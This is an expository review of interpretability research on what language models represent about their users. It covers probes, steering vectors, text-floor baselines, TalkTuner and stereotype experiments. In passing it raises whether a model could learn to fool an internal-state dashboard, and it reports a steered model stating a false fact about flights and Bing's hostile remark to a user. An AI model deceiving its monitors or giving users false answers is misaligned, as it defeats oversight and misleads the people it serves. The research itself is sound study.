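# Internal User Models in Language Models: What Interpretability Shows, and Whether It Can Tell a User's Values from a Model's Own Goals

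## What a user model is and how researchers look inside a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, infer things about their users and adjust their answers to fit. In Portuguese, the adjustment shows in the grammar, because a speaker usually has to choose a masculine or feminine form for the other person. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT used masculine forms for its user, even while helping her choose clothes for a formal event. It switched to feminine forms when she said she was thinking of wearing a dress, the only cue the paper mentions.

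In English, the grammar doesn't show this effect, but it appears in other ways. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit research group Transluce describe a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, and if the user asks what the capital is, it answers Paris. If the user had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing instead, the model would have given answers for Japan. Choi and colleagues argue that the model must be inferring something about the user, because its answers are consistent with one another and change with the cue.

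This evidence leaves open what kind of inference the model is making. Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the Portuguese switch reflects the statistics of the training text. Even a giant Markov chain, a program that picks each word from tallies of what tends to follow the words before it, could in principle produce it. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that language models are unreliable at describing how they arrived at an answer and often give convincing but spurious explanations. Researchers therefore examine the numbers a model computes between reading a message and answering it.

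### The user model and what it is not

A user model is what a language model's internal state encodes about the person it is talking to. The language model is the whole system, and the user model is something within it. Age, gender and nationality are the usual examples of what is encoded. Viégas and Wattenberg also include the user's mental state and the system's judgement of the user, and cite a widely reported chat in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone, "You have not been a good user." Choi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature of the internal state belongs to the user model only if it correlates with the attribute and also causally influences the answers. The looser definition is more convenient to start from because many experiments establish only the correlation.

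Some assistants have a memory feature, which saves notes about the user as text and adds them to later conversations. A person can read, correct or delete these notes. The user model instead consists of numbers that the language model computes afresh as it processes each conversation. A saved note is part of the text from which the model computes these numbers, but deleting the note would not stop the model from inferring the same thing from the user's next message. For recommender systems, *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares written profiles, which people can interpret but engineers find hard to optimise, with learned lists of numbers that represent each user, which work well for retrieval but are hard to interpret.

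The system model is the network's model of itself. It might represent whether the network is producing fiction or fact, or whether its answer is deceptive. Viégas and Wattenberg chose the term over "self-model" to avoid suggesting consciousness. A system model could be wrong. For example, a network could represent itself as helpful but behave otherwise.

The user's real attributes may also differ from the model's representation of them. Suppose a father asks for advice about dresses without saying they are for his daughter, and the model's internal state represents him as a woman. A tool that reads "female" from that state has read the model correctly, even though the user is a man. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, conclude that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth, because the object of study is who the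 model takes the user to be. Choi and colleagues take a similar position and compare their readings with the model's later answers as well as with the facts about the user.

### The proposal to display both models

The terms "user model" and "system model", as used here, come from a 2023 proposal about interface design. Viégas and Wattenberg argued that chatbots should have instruments, as cars and ovens do, in the form of a dashboard beside the conversation that shows the current state of both models. They wrote that a 53-year-old in London would want to know if the fashion advice on the screen was meant for a teenager in Cleveland. They also thought the dashboard could help with safety, because if a system ever tried to harm people, a readout of its internal state would give users information that the system itself might not have. They asked whether a system could learn to fool the readout,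 but left the question open.

The proposal depends on two conjectures: that neural networks contain interpretable models of parts of the world, and that showing these models to people would be useful. Viégas and Wattenberg called the essay speculative and said they had found no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large system. They also considered it plausible that a language model is instead a haphazard collection of statistics. But a dashboard would need only a few readable quantities that affect the system's behaviour, even if the rest of the network were disorderly.

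Two years later, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) restated their position with more evidence in *Dashboards for AI*. They cite a growing literature in which researchers both read internal quantities and use them to control a model's output. Their main support on user models is the study by Chen and colleagues, which comes from their own laboratory at Harvard and produced a working dashboard, TalkTuner.

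### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. It first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The individual units in the MLP are called neurons.

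Activations are the numbers that the model computes inside its layers while it processes a particular text. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. Since a user model is about the person in the current conversation, it has to be in the activations, although the weights determine how the model computes it.

Most of the experiments on user models take their activations from the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use this name for the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In a notation close to that of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

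rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of the attention block, mᵢ is the output of the MLP, and r₀ is the vector for the token itself. After the last layer the model converts the result into a score for every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds to it remains there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

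In the Portuguese conversation, a layer could add information relevant to the user's gender at the position of the word "dress". Attention blocks in later layers could then copy that information to the positions that follow, making it available when the model produces a masculine or feminine adjective. The architecture allows this, but only an experiment can show whether a given model works this way.

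In Llama-2-Chat-13B, the openly available chat model from Meta that Chen and colleagues studied, the residual stream at each position is a vector of 5,120 numbers. There is no reason to expect any one of them to represent gender. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the space in which these vectors lie, change the weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Because the individual coordinates have no special status, researchers look instead for directions in the space, each of which is a particular weighted combination of all 5,120 numbers.

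### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. The usual kind is linear. If x₁ to xₙ are the activations at one token position and θ₁ to θₙ are the probe's weights, the probe computes

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. To fit the weights, researchers run labelled conversations through the language model, record the activations, and adjust θ until p is high for conversations with the label and low for the others. The language model does not change. Where an attribute has several values, Chen and colleagues train one probe for each. For age, one probe separates adolescents from all other age groups, another separates older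 adults, and so on. The probe is deliberately simple. Because a weighted sum can do little inference of its own, if it succeeds, the information was probably in the activations in an accessible form.

Steering changes the activations during a run in order to see how the output changes. In the commonest version researchers replace the vector x by

x + N·v

where v is a direction and N sets how far to push along it. With N at zero nothing happens, and a negative N pushes the opposite way. The weights of a probe can serve as v. Another choice is a difference of averages: Holmov and colleagues take the average internal state over conversations in which the model treats the user as female, subtract the corresponding average for male, and use the result to push the model from one to the other. The model then continues from the altered vector, while the text of the conversation stays as it was.

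An activation decoder is a more flexible tool than a single direction. It is a language model that researchers train to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, a task introduced in *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024). Choi and colleagues use one to ask which nationality the model attributes to the user. Their decoder can also answer questions about attributes that were absent from its training.

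A circuit is a small set of a model's components and the causal connections among them that together account for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb in a standard grammar test.

### Presence, use and role

Research on user models has to establish whether a language model contains information about the user, whether it uses that information, and whether the information functions as a fact about the user or as one of the model's own goals.

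A high probe score does not by itself show that a model represents the user, because the probe may respond to the words in the conversation and not to anything about the person. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, ask whether a probe has found "a world model or a word model". Their example is a probe for socioeconomic status that classifies the user as wealthy after the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" To distinguish the two, they compared sentences in which the user has a car of some brand with sentences in which George reports that a friend has one, using brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce. Both sentences in a pair name the same brand, but only the first is direct evidence of the user's wealth. They took the result as evidence for a user model. However, the test covers only one attribute and a narrow type of sentence. *How High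 Is 0.6?* (2026) has since raised the same doubt more generally, reporting that wording alone predicts the attributes in the data of Chen and colleagues about as well as their probes do.

A model can represent information about the user without any later layer using it. A probe cannot detect this, because it is a separate classifier that finds whatever helps its own prediction. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. For example, if they steer the represented gender from female to male and keep the user's words the same, advice on what to wear to a formal event should shift towards men's clothing. Choi and colleagues include this kind of test in their definition of a user model, and a dashboard would need to pass it for its controls to work.

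A probe can show that information is present in a model, and steering can show that the model uses it, but neither shows what role the information plays. If a user cares about animal welfare, the model may represent this as a fact about the user, or it may have its own goal of protecting animals, which would guide its answers whoever the user was. A probe for animal welfare could score well in both cases. Steering could also change the answers in both cases, because an assistant that tries to be helpful will act on what it represents its user as wanting. This problem hardly arises for age or gender, which nobody would mistake for one of the model's goals. Most experiments so far concern such attributes, and there is much less evidence on values, where the distinction matters.

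## Reading a user's attributes from a model's activations

A user attribute is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations better than chance in conversations the probe was not trained on. Chance accuracy is 0.5 for two equally common genders and 0.25 for four equally common age groups.

Decoding a user's attribute from a model's activations is only weak evidence that the model has inferred it. The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the user than the text does (the data-processing inequality). If a message reveals the user's age, the age can be decoded from the message itself, or from a model that only passes the words along. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with age in a particular dataset, such as an interest in certain topics. And because the probe is trained to predict the researchers'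 labels, it can be right even when the model represents the user incorrectly.

### Authors before users

Researchers probed language models for the traits of a text's writer before they probed them for the traits of a user. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) probed RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two families of models that encode text but do not chat, for the gender and age of people who had written reviews and social media posts. The probe was a small two-layer network trained on activations averaged over all the tokens of a text. Its success depended heavily on the kind of text. For gender, the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms, with a maximum of 100) was about 81 on Facebook posts by public figures but only about 57 on posts by members of Congress, who write more formally.

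Researchers can also ask a chat model directly. For the 2024 post *Language Models Model Us*, researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of a set of old dating profiles and asked it about the writer. It was right about gender in 86% of cases, education in 79% and ethnicity in 82%. A baseline that used only how common each group was scored 50%, 56% and 60%. For age and sexual orientation, the model's probability estimates scored worse than the baseline's. Because the researchers suspected that explicit giveaways might explain the result for gender, they removed profiles with gendered words, and accuracy fell by only two percentage points. They chose demographic traits because some datasets pair them with people's writing, though they thought that beliefs and personality mattered more but were harder to measure.

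A dating profile describes its author, but most requests to a chatbot do not describe the user. A model that can name someone's gender when asked may not infer it when the person wants a recipe. The post suggested that a model able to answer confidently probably represents the answer internally, and that interpretability tools could look for that representation.

### The TalkTuner probes

In the TalkTuner study, Chen and colleagues read user attributes from a model's activations. They had few real conversations with known user attributes, so they asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and collected 13,900 conversations. The attributes covered four age groups, two genders, and three levels each of education and socioeconomic status.

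To read an attribute, Chen and colleagues ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence in the assistant's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is". They ran the text through Llama-2-Chat-13B and trained a probe on the residual stream at the last token of that sentence. The model is about to name the attribute at that point, so the activations there should contain any information it has about the attribute. On held-out validation conversations, these reading probes reached accuracies of 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. The control probes, which they used for steering, read the activations at the end of the user's message and scored slightly lower, between 0.91 and 0.96.

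The probes were more accurate on later layers, and Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that they weren't just picking up words. If the raw text were enough, they reasoned, a probe on an early layer should do as well as one on a late layer. The improvement suggests that the model computes something about the user between those layers.

The position of the reading probe weakens this argument. Before the first layer, the residual stream at the last token contains only that token's vector, which is the same in every conversation. Accuracy therefore has to start at chance, and it will rise as attention blocks bring in information from the user's messages, even if that information is only the words. Lauscher and colleagues averaged over every token, so their probes' accuracy did not have to start at chance. Most of their models encoded gender and age best in the higher layers, but the trend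 was reversed on some datasets. A rise with depth at a single position is good evidence that the model gathers information there, but much weaker evidence that the information is about a person.

### The text floor

Pranjal Garg, an independent researcher, tested the worry about wording directly in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint from October 2026. Garg's proposal is to read every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that one can reach from a deliberately restricted description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score that one could reach from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom. Formally, if T is the property to predict and O is the restricted description,

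floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

Var(T) measures how much the property varies, and the numerator measures how much variation remains, on average, for someone who knows O. If O settles the matter completely, the floor is 1, and if O is no help, it is 0. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is then

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

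A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the restricted description, and a U of 1 means it extracts all the information the input contains about the attribute. U is negative when the probe does worse than the restricted description.

Garg first tried this where both reference points were known exactly. Small transformers learned to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The right weight for each study depends on how much the studies truly differ from one another, which the models had to infer from the results. When Garg switched to data with more measurement noise, the data contained less information about the total weight, but the models extracted about the same share of it. The score of a probe for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U barely moved, from 0.78 to 0.82, although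 the drop in the probe's score alone could suggest that the representation had stopped working.

For a user's attributes, the restricted description is the wording of the conversation. To get the text floor, Garg trained simple classifiers on counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters in the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released, without using any language model. The text contains all the information in principle, so the floor measures how much a simple classifier can learn from the wording with only the probe's training data. A language model could add to this through knowledge from its own training or through computation. Garg set the ceiling at 1 because nobody knows the true ceiling.

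The table gives the floors, with 95% intervals in brackets, next to the accuracies from the TalkTuner study. The last column gives the accuracy of a text classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's.

| Attribute | Chance | Text floor | Reading probe | Control probe | Text classifier across generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
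| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe falls within the floor's interval, and every control probe falls below the floor's central estimate. The floors are almost the same when computed from the user's turns alone, so the cues are in what the role-played user writes and not in the assistant's replies.

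A probe has the most room to beat the floor on gender. The reading probe scores 0.94 against a floor of 0.92, so U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, or a quarter of the headroom. (Garg gives 0.27, from unrounded figures.) U is very sensitive to the floor estimate. It would be 0.45 if the floor were 0.89, the bottom of its interval, and zero if the floor were 0.94, the top. For education, U is negative. Because the headroom is so small, Garg relies on comparing the probe with the floor directly. I see no better way to use these data, and on that comparison I think the two are indistinguishable.

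Some of the cues come from the model that generated the conversations rather than from the user's attribute. When the text classifier was applied to Llama-2-Chat's conversations instead of GPT-3.5's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, still far above chance. A comparison with GPT-4 also suggests that some cues are specific to the dataset. When Chen and colleagues checked their data by asking GPT-4 to identify the role-played users' attributes, it recovered the intended age in 88% of cases. A classifier using word counts reached 98%, presumably because it learned patterns from thousands of labelled examples that a reader of a single conversation would not know.

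Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a user model. The role-players wrote their lines to reveal the attribute, so the probes could reach these scores whether the model has a detailed picture of its user or none at all. The analysis is a single-author preprint, and it compares new text classifiers with published probe scores without retraining the probes, so the two may not have been tested on exactly the same conversations. However, others can easily check the floors, which require only public data and a standard classifier.

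### A probe claim that survives

Some probes pass the same check. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true, and that a truth probe trained on one set of statements works on others. Garg found a text floor of 0.97 to 0.99 on statements about which of two numbers is larger, so a probe trained and tested on those statements can show very little. Transfer between datasets is more informative. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 0.49, about chance, on statements about Spanish–English translations. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer, which is 94% of the headroom above the text classifier.

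Some probes transferred less well. Those trained on statements about cities scored 0.75 and 0.37, depending on model size, on the same statements with "not" inserted. But if a probe still works when the wording no longer helps, it must be using something the model computed. The TalkTuner study doesn't allow this comparison, because it gives no score for a reading probe trained on one generator's conversations and tested on the other's.

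A convincing test for user attributes would need a similar difference between training and test data. Researchers would need to test the probe on conversations whose format and cues were absent from its training data, preferably from real people who were not playing a part. They would also need to test a text classifier on the same conversations.

### From role-play to Reddit

*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and again found directions in the residual stream for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. The training conversations were still role-played. The researchers originally included non-binary users but dropped the category because the generated text confused gender identity with sexual orientation, which suggests that the role-play drew on some mistaken ideas about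 the people it portrayed.

In a new test, probes trained on the synthetic conversations predicted Reddit users' self-reported gender from their comments with 89.5% accuracy, without further training. The comments were written by real people and in a different format, so patterns in GPT-3.5's writing can't fully explain the probes' accuracy.

The poster gives no text floor for the transfer, though, and real men and women on Reddit may differ in some of the same words as the role-played ones. It also doesn't give the proportions of men and women in the sample. Men wrote 79% of the Reddit posts that Lauscher and colleagues used, so always answering "man" would have scored 79% there. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) shows that simple tools can be enough for the task. Agarwalla and Sayer turned Reddit comments into lists of numbers with a small embedding model, trained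 simple classifiers on them, and beat always guessing the most common gender by 0.25 in F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their embedding model had learned from Reddit text, and they kept only the most promising combinations of forum and trait, so this is not a text floor for the 2025 result.

Chen and colleagues also deleted words from the user's messages one at a time and recorded how the probe's reading changed. This shows which words affect the reading, but a probe that only tracked wording would also respond to deletions. In their abstract, they call the analysis delicate because it involves reading subtle cues among confounding variables. The rest of their evidence comes from changing the activations, which bears on whether the model uses the information. On decoding, the follow-up narrows the objection about wording but doesn't answer it.

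### Cues the probe has not learned

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, raised a related complaint about the TalkTuner data. The role-playing models conveyed a user's attributes largely through their own stereotypes, so nobody could separate the effect of the attribute from that of the stereotype. To separate them, Neplenbroek et al. built 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, the user begins by stating an attribute, such as being 16 years old, and in others the user states none. The user then makes six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, with items that are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

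Neplenbroek and colleagues trained the probes only on the introductions. Unlike the TalkTuner probes, these had a "no information" option for users who had stated nothing. They then applied the probes to conversations where the only cues were stereotypical items. For Gemma 2, the share of conversations that the probe classified as having an Asian user rose from 7.4% with neutral items to 98.8% with stereotypically Asian ones. For Llama 3.1, it rose from zero to 24.6%. A third model, OLMo 2, showed weaker effects.

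This result is the closest counterpart to the transfer of truth probes between datasets. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not measure how well a classifier could do from the text alone, but one trained only on introductions would have little information linking miso soup to the group. That link almost certainly came from the language model.

The probe could still be detecting a link between a food and a group, with no user involved. When the stereotypes clashed with the attribute that white and non-binary users had stated to Gemma, the probe read the stereotyped group more often than the stated one (at least 56% of conversations, compared with at most 39%). Gemma may be revising its representation of the user despite what the user said, or the probe may be responding to the topic, which by then has filled six rounds of conversation. The readings also drifted when the items were neutral, with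 the age probes for Llama and Gemma tending towards "child". Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than single readings, which are all a dashboard can show.

### Real users

Template conversations differ greatly from ordinary use. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections of real conversations whose participants had reported their own attributes. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries, who talked about whatever they liked, their values or something controversial. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States, most of which began from a prepared opening prompt.

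Probes on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 beat both random guessing and always choosing the largest group in some of the later layers, except for Gemma on education in PRISM. But the scores were low. The best F1, averaged with equal weight for each group, was around 40 when the probe chose among all the groups and around 70 when it chose between two groups of equal size. Gemma's scores stayed around 30 on the Community Alignment data, where the attributes include political stance, the one closest to a value. These figures are not on the same scale as the TalkTuner accuracies, but the gap is too large for the choice of measure to explain.

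A much larger model did little better when asked directly. Kimi K2.6, which Neplenbroek and colleagues describe as a frontier reasoning model, beat always guessing the largest group for only two of seven attributes in PRISM, gender and English proficiency. It mostly overpredicted common answers such as "male" and "18–34 years old".

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to infer who their users are from a single realistic conversation. Garg's framework allows for another explanation. A request for travel tips may contain almost nothing about the user's age, in which case no reader could do much better. Consistent with this, English proficiency, which shows in the writing itself, was the easiest attribute to predict. Even the modest scores may partly reflect topic, since younger participants talked more often about looking for a job, and a probe could detect that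 topic even if the model represented nothing about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared their probes with guessing, not with a text classifier. A text classifier would give a floor for accuracy on these conversations, and human readers guessing the same attributes would give at least a rough idea of the ceiling.

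## Changing the represented user and watching the answers change

A model uses its representation of the user if changing that representation, while keeping the conversation text the same, changes what the model writes. Being able to decode the representation isn't enough to show that the model uses it.

How a model uses its representation of the user also depends on the request. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat directly for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. For one of these refusals, they converted the activations of the intermediate layers into next-word predictions. The correct gender was the top prediction until the last two layers overrode it. The model represented the user's gender but left it out of that answer, and the same information could still affect its advice about clothes.

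Comparing the answers that different users get can't show whether a language model uses its representation of the user. If it recommends a Mercedes to someone who mentions a yacht and a Kia to someone who mentions a payday loan, it may be responding to those words directly. With steering, researchers can run the same message twice and vary only the vector they add to the model's activations. This shows whether later layers respond to the added vector, but not whether the representation affects the answers in ordinary conversations. To show that, researchers would have to remove the representation and find that the answers no longer fit the user.

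### The TalkTuner interventions

For each of their four attributes, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. One gender question was how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had Llama-2-Chat-13B answer every question twice, steering it towards a different group each time. The pairs were older adult and adolescent, female and male, college and some schooling, and high and low socioeconomic status.

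The researchers steered the model by adding the control probe's weights for the chosen group, multiplied by a strength of 8, to the residual stream at layers 20 to 29. They did this at the last token of the input and repeated it until the answer was complete. They had chosen the layers and strength using a few other questions. For comparison, they also moved the activations the same distance along the reading probes' weights. The model always picked its most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

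GPT-4 then received the two answers in random order and had to pick the one "more targeted to" a named group, such as female users. A correct choice counted as a success. Guessing would succeed on about 15 of the 30 questions.

| Attribute | Control probe | Reading probe | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 of 30 (1.00) | 27 of 30 (0.90) | 3 |
| Gender | 28 of 30 (0.93) | 24 of 30 (0.80) | 4 |
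| Education | 30 of 30 (1.00) | 26 of 30 (0.87) | 4 |
| Socioeconomic status | 29 of 30 (0.97) | 28 of 30 (0.93) | 1 |

Even the lowest score, 24 of 30, would come up less than once in a thousand tries if GPT-4 were guessing, so the vectors clearly change the answers in the expected direction. It is less certain that the control probes work better than the reading probes. The difference is only one question on socioeconomic status, and on any single attribute it could be luck. Over all 120 questions, the control probes succeeded on 117 and the reading probes on 105, a difference that is less likely to be luck.

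The scores are based on pairs of answers, both from steered runs, so GPT-4 could match them correctly even if steering had an effect in only one of the two. Some questions also imply the user's gender or age. One asks for the best practices for shaving facial hair, and another for tips on staying independent "as I age". Steering towards a woman in the first case, or an adolescent in the second, conflicts with the wording of the question.

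The vectors changed both the style and the substance of the answers. When steered towards a user with little schooling, the model explained molecular biology with emojis, compared DNA to a special book, and wrongly described a protein as a new copy of the cell. When Chen and colleagues steered it harder towards high socioeconomic status, it recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments. Random disruption would be unlikely to produce such a graded response.

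In Chen and colleagues' most striking example, a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. Llama-2-Chat at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights, which is false. Recommending the cheaper flight would have been ordinary tailoring, but the model changed a fact that doesn't depend on who is asking. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect the error. This single example shows that such errors can happen, but not how often.

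### Why the best probe need not be the best vector to add

The reading probes were better than the control probes at predicting attributes but worse at steering. The difference in prediction was larger on text by real people. In an early version of the Reddit test, Chen and colleagues applied both kinds of probe to comments by 3,044 users. For gender, the reading probe scored 0.85 and the control probe 0.70. These scores average the accuracy for men and for women, so chance is 0.5.

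Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steer better because they were trained on activations from just before the model carries out many different requests, while the reading probes were trained only on activations from just before it names the attribute. They also found that pushing activations along a reading probe's weights moved them outside the range that real conversations produce, while a suitable push along a control probe's weights did not.

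A toy example shows how reading and steering can come apart. Suppose that two activations are

x₁ = a + n and x₂ = n

where a is 1 if the user is female and 0 if he is male, and n is variation unrelated to gender, such as how formal the message is. The best probe computes x₁ − x₂, which equals a exactly, so its weights are (1, −1). But if a male user became female and the message stayed equally formal, the activations would change by (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would also lower x₂, and later layers might respond as if the message had become less formal. The probe needs x₂ to cancel the noise, whereas a good steering vector should leave x₂ alone.

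Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes. Their formula is

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the average activation for texts with some concept minus the average for texts without it. Σ describes how the activations vary together within each group, and I is the identity matrix. λ controls how much the direction corrects for that variation. In the toy example, if n has a variance of 1, the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1). This approaches the probe, (1, −1), as λ nears zero, and the difference of averages, (1, 0), as λ grows very large.

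Sadeghi and Becker applied these directions to truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared steering vectors at an equal side effect, measured by how much each vector changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. Otherwise, a vector could look better merely because it disturbed the model more. Chen and colleagues had equalised only the distance.

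The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of averages. But in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than to the best probe. The best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of averages, while the best probe for sentiment steered about as well.

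Sadeghi and Becker did not test user attributes, and they computed their probes from a formula rather than training them. Their result therefore supports the general point but does not explain the gap in the TalkTuner study, where the two kinds of probe learned from different token positions. It also means that a model may still use an attribute even if adding the probe's weights leaves the answers unchanged, because those weights may be the wrong vector to add.

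### A female user or female content

Suppose a user asks for three novels, researchers add a "female" vector, and the model recommends three novels about women. The model may represent the user as a woman and choose books it associates with women readers. Or the vector may have made female-themed words more probable without changing how the model represents the user. GPT-4 would count both cases as successes because it is asked about the content of the answers.

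This objection is hard to dismiss because, in the training data, wording alone predicts the labels about as well as the TalkTuner probes do (the text floor). The probes' weights may therefore partly track the topics that the role-played women and men talked about.

One observation by Chen and colleagues counts somewhat against the objection. When they steered towards high socioeconomic status with the reading probe, the model recommended luxury cars but kept its usual greeting. With the control probe, it also changed the greeting to "Good day to you, sir/madam!" A greeting is directed at the user, so this looks like a change in the model's representation of the user. But writing about luxury goods tends to be formal, so a vector for upmarket content might have produced the same greeting.

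Random vectors would partly address this problem, because they show how much any steering of similar strength changes the answers. In a separate experiment on factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown". Among questions that the models had got wrong and answered inconsistently, the share they declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random vector with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Answers that a model is unsure of can evidently change under steering in an arbitrary direction. If Llama-2-Chat was unsure about flights to Hawaii, some random vectors might also have removed the direct flights from its answer.

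Comparing a steering vector with random vectors doesn't show whether it represents a female user or female content, however, since either would outperform them. To find out, researchers could steer the represented user from male to female and ask what the user's brother should wear to a wedding. If the vector changes only the represented user, the model should still suggest a suit. If it suggests a dress, the vector is changing the content regardless of whom it is for. Viégas and Wattenberg tested a probe in a similar way, using sentences about a friend's car. The steering test suits gender better than socioeconomic status, because a rich user probably has a richer brother than a poor user does, so suggesting a more expensive hotel for the brother could be a sensible inference.

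Researchers should also check attributes they did not mean to change. If steering gender lets GPT-4 identify which answer suits a less educated user, the vector encodes more than gender, or the model links the two attributes. When steering, Chen and colleagues assumed that the model represents the attributes independently.

They describe no test with random vectors, third-person questions or unrelated attributes. Their experiment is good evidence that the model's answers depend on these directions, but it doesn't show whether the directions work by changing the represented user. Researchers can also intervene using activation decoders and neuron circuits, but those experiments would need the same controls.

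### Stated identities and competing cues

Neplenbroek and colleagues used steering to correct the user model in their template conversations where stereotypes clash with the user's stated identity. The stereotypes shifted the probe readings most in Gemma. In Llama and OLMo they mostly affected only the gender readings, and Llama's probe predicted the stereotyped gender in up to 39% of conversations.

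Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked the models indirect questions, such as what to wear to a black-tie wedding, and used keywords to find answers that mentioned exactly one group. Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 20 percentage points more often than it did after neutral conversations. When the user asked directly "What is my gender?", Gemma never named the stereotyped one, so direct questions alone would not have revealed the effect, as with Llama-2-Chat's refusals.

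To counter the stereotypes, they added the weights of the probe for the stated group at ten of the later layers while the model answered the test questions. To measure the effect, they recorded which group the model gave the highest probability as the next word after "I think the gender of this user is", and counted the answers that mentioned only the stated group, separately for direct and indirect questions. The table shows Gemma's gender results for the next word and for indirect questions.

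| Stated gender | Stereotypes in the conversation | Stated group most probable, before and after steering | Indirect answers mentioning only the stated group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Male | 82% → 100% | 41% → 69% |
| Male | Female | 51% → 100% | 46% → 81% |
| Non-binary | Female | 2% → 84% | 31% → 76% |
| Non-binary | Male | 0% → 98% | 27% → 73% |

Steering moved Gemma towards the stated gender on both measures in the table, most strongly for non-binary users. Answers to the direct question changed less. The share that mentioned only the stated gender rose by 3 to 17 percentage points. Steering also worked for race, although less completely. For example, for Hispanic users with stereotypically Black interests, the stated group was the most probable in 69% of conversations after steering, up from 14%.

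All three measures are vulnerable to the objection about content. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained these probes on introductions in which users call themselves "a man", "a boy" or "a son", and they scored the answers by counting words for the group, including pronouns. A vector that only promoted such words would therefore score well. In one example, they asked Gemma for a story about a male user enjoying his favourite hobby and steered towards "male" with increasing strength. At their usual strength of 200, Gemma wrote about a man in his garden. At 500, the man sat in his "working son", an armchair, and at a higher strength the text became endless repetitions about a son. Any large enough push will ruin a model's writing, but the repetition of "son" suggests that the vector carried vocabulary from the introductions, though it may also have carried information about the user.

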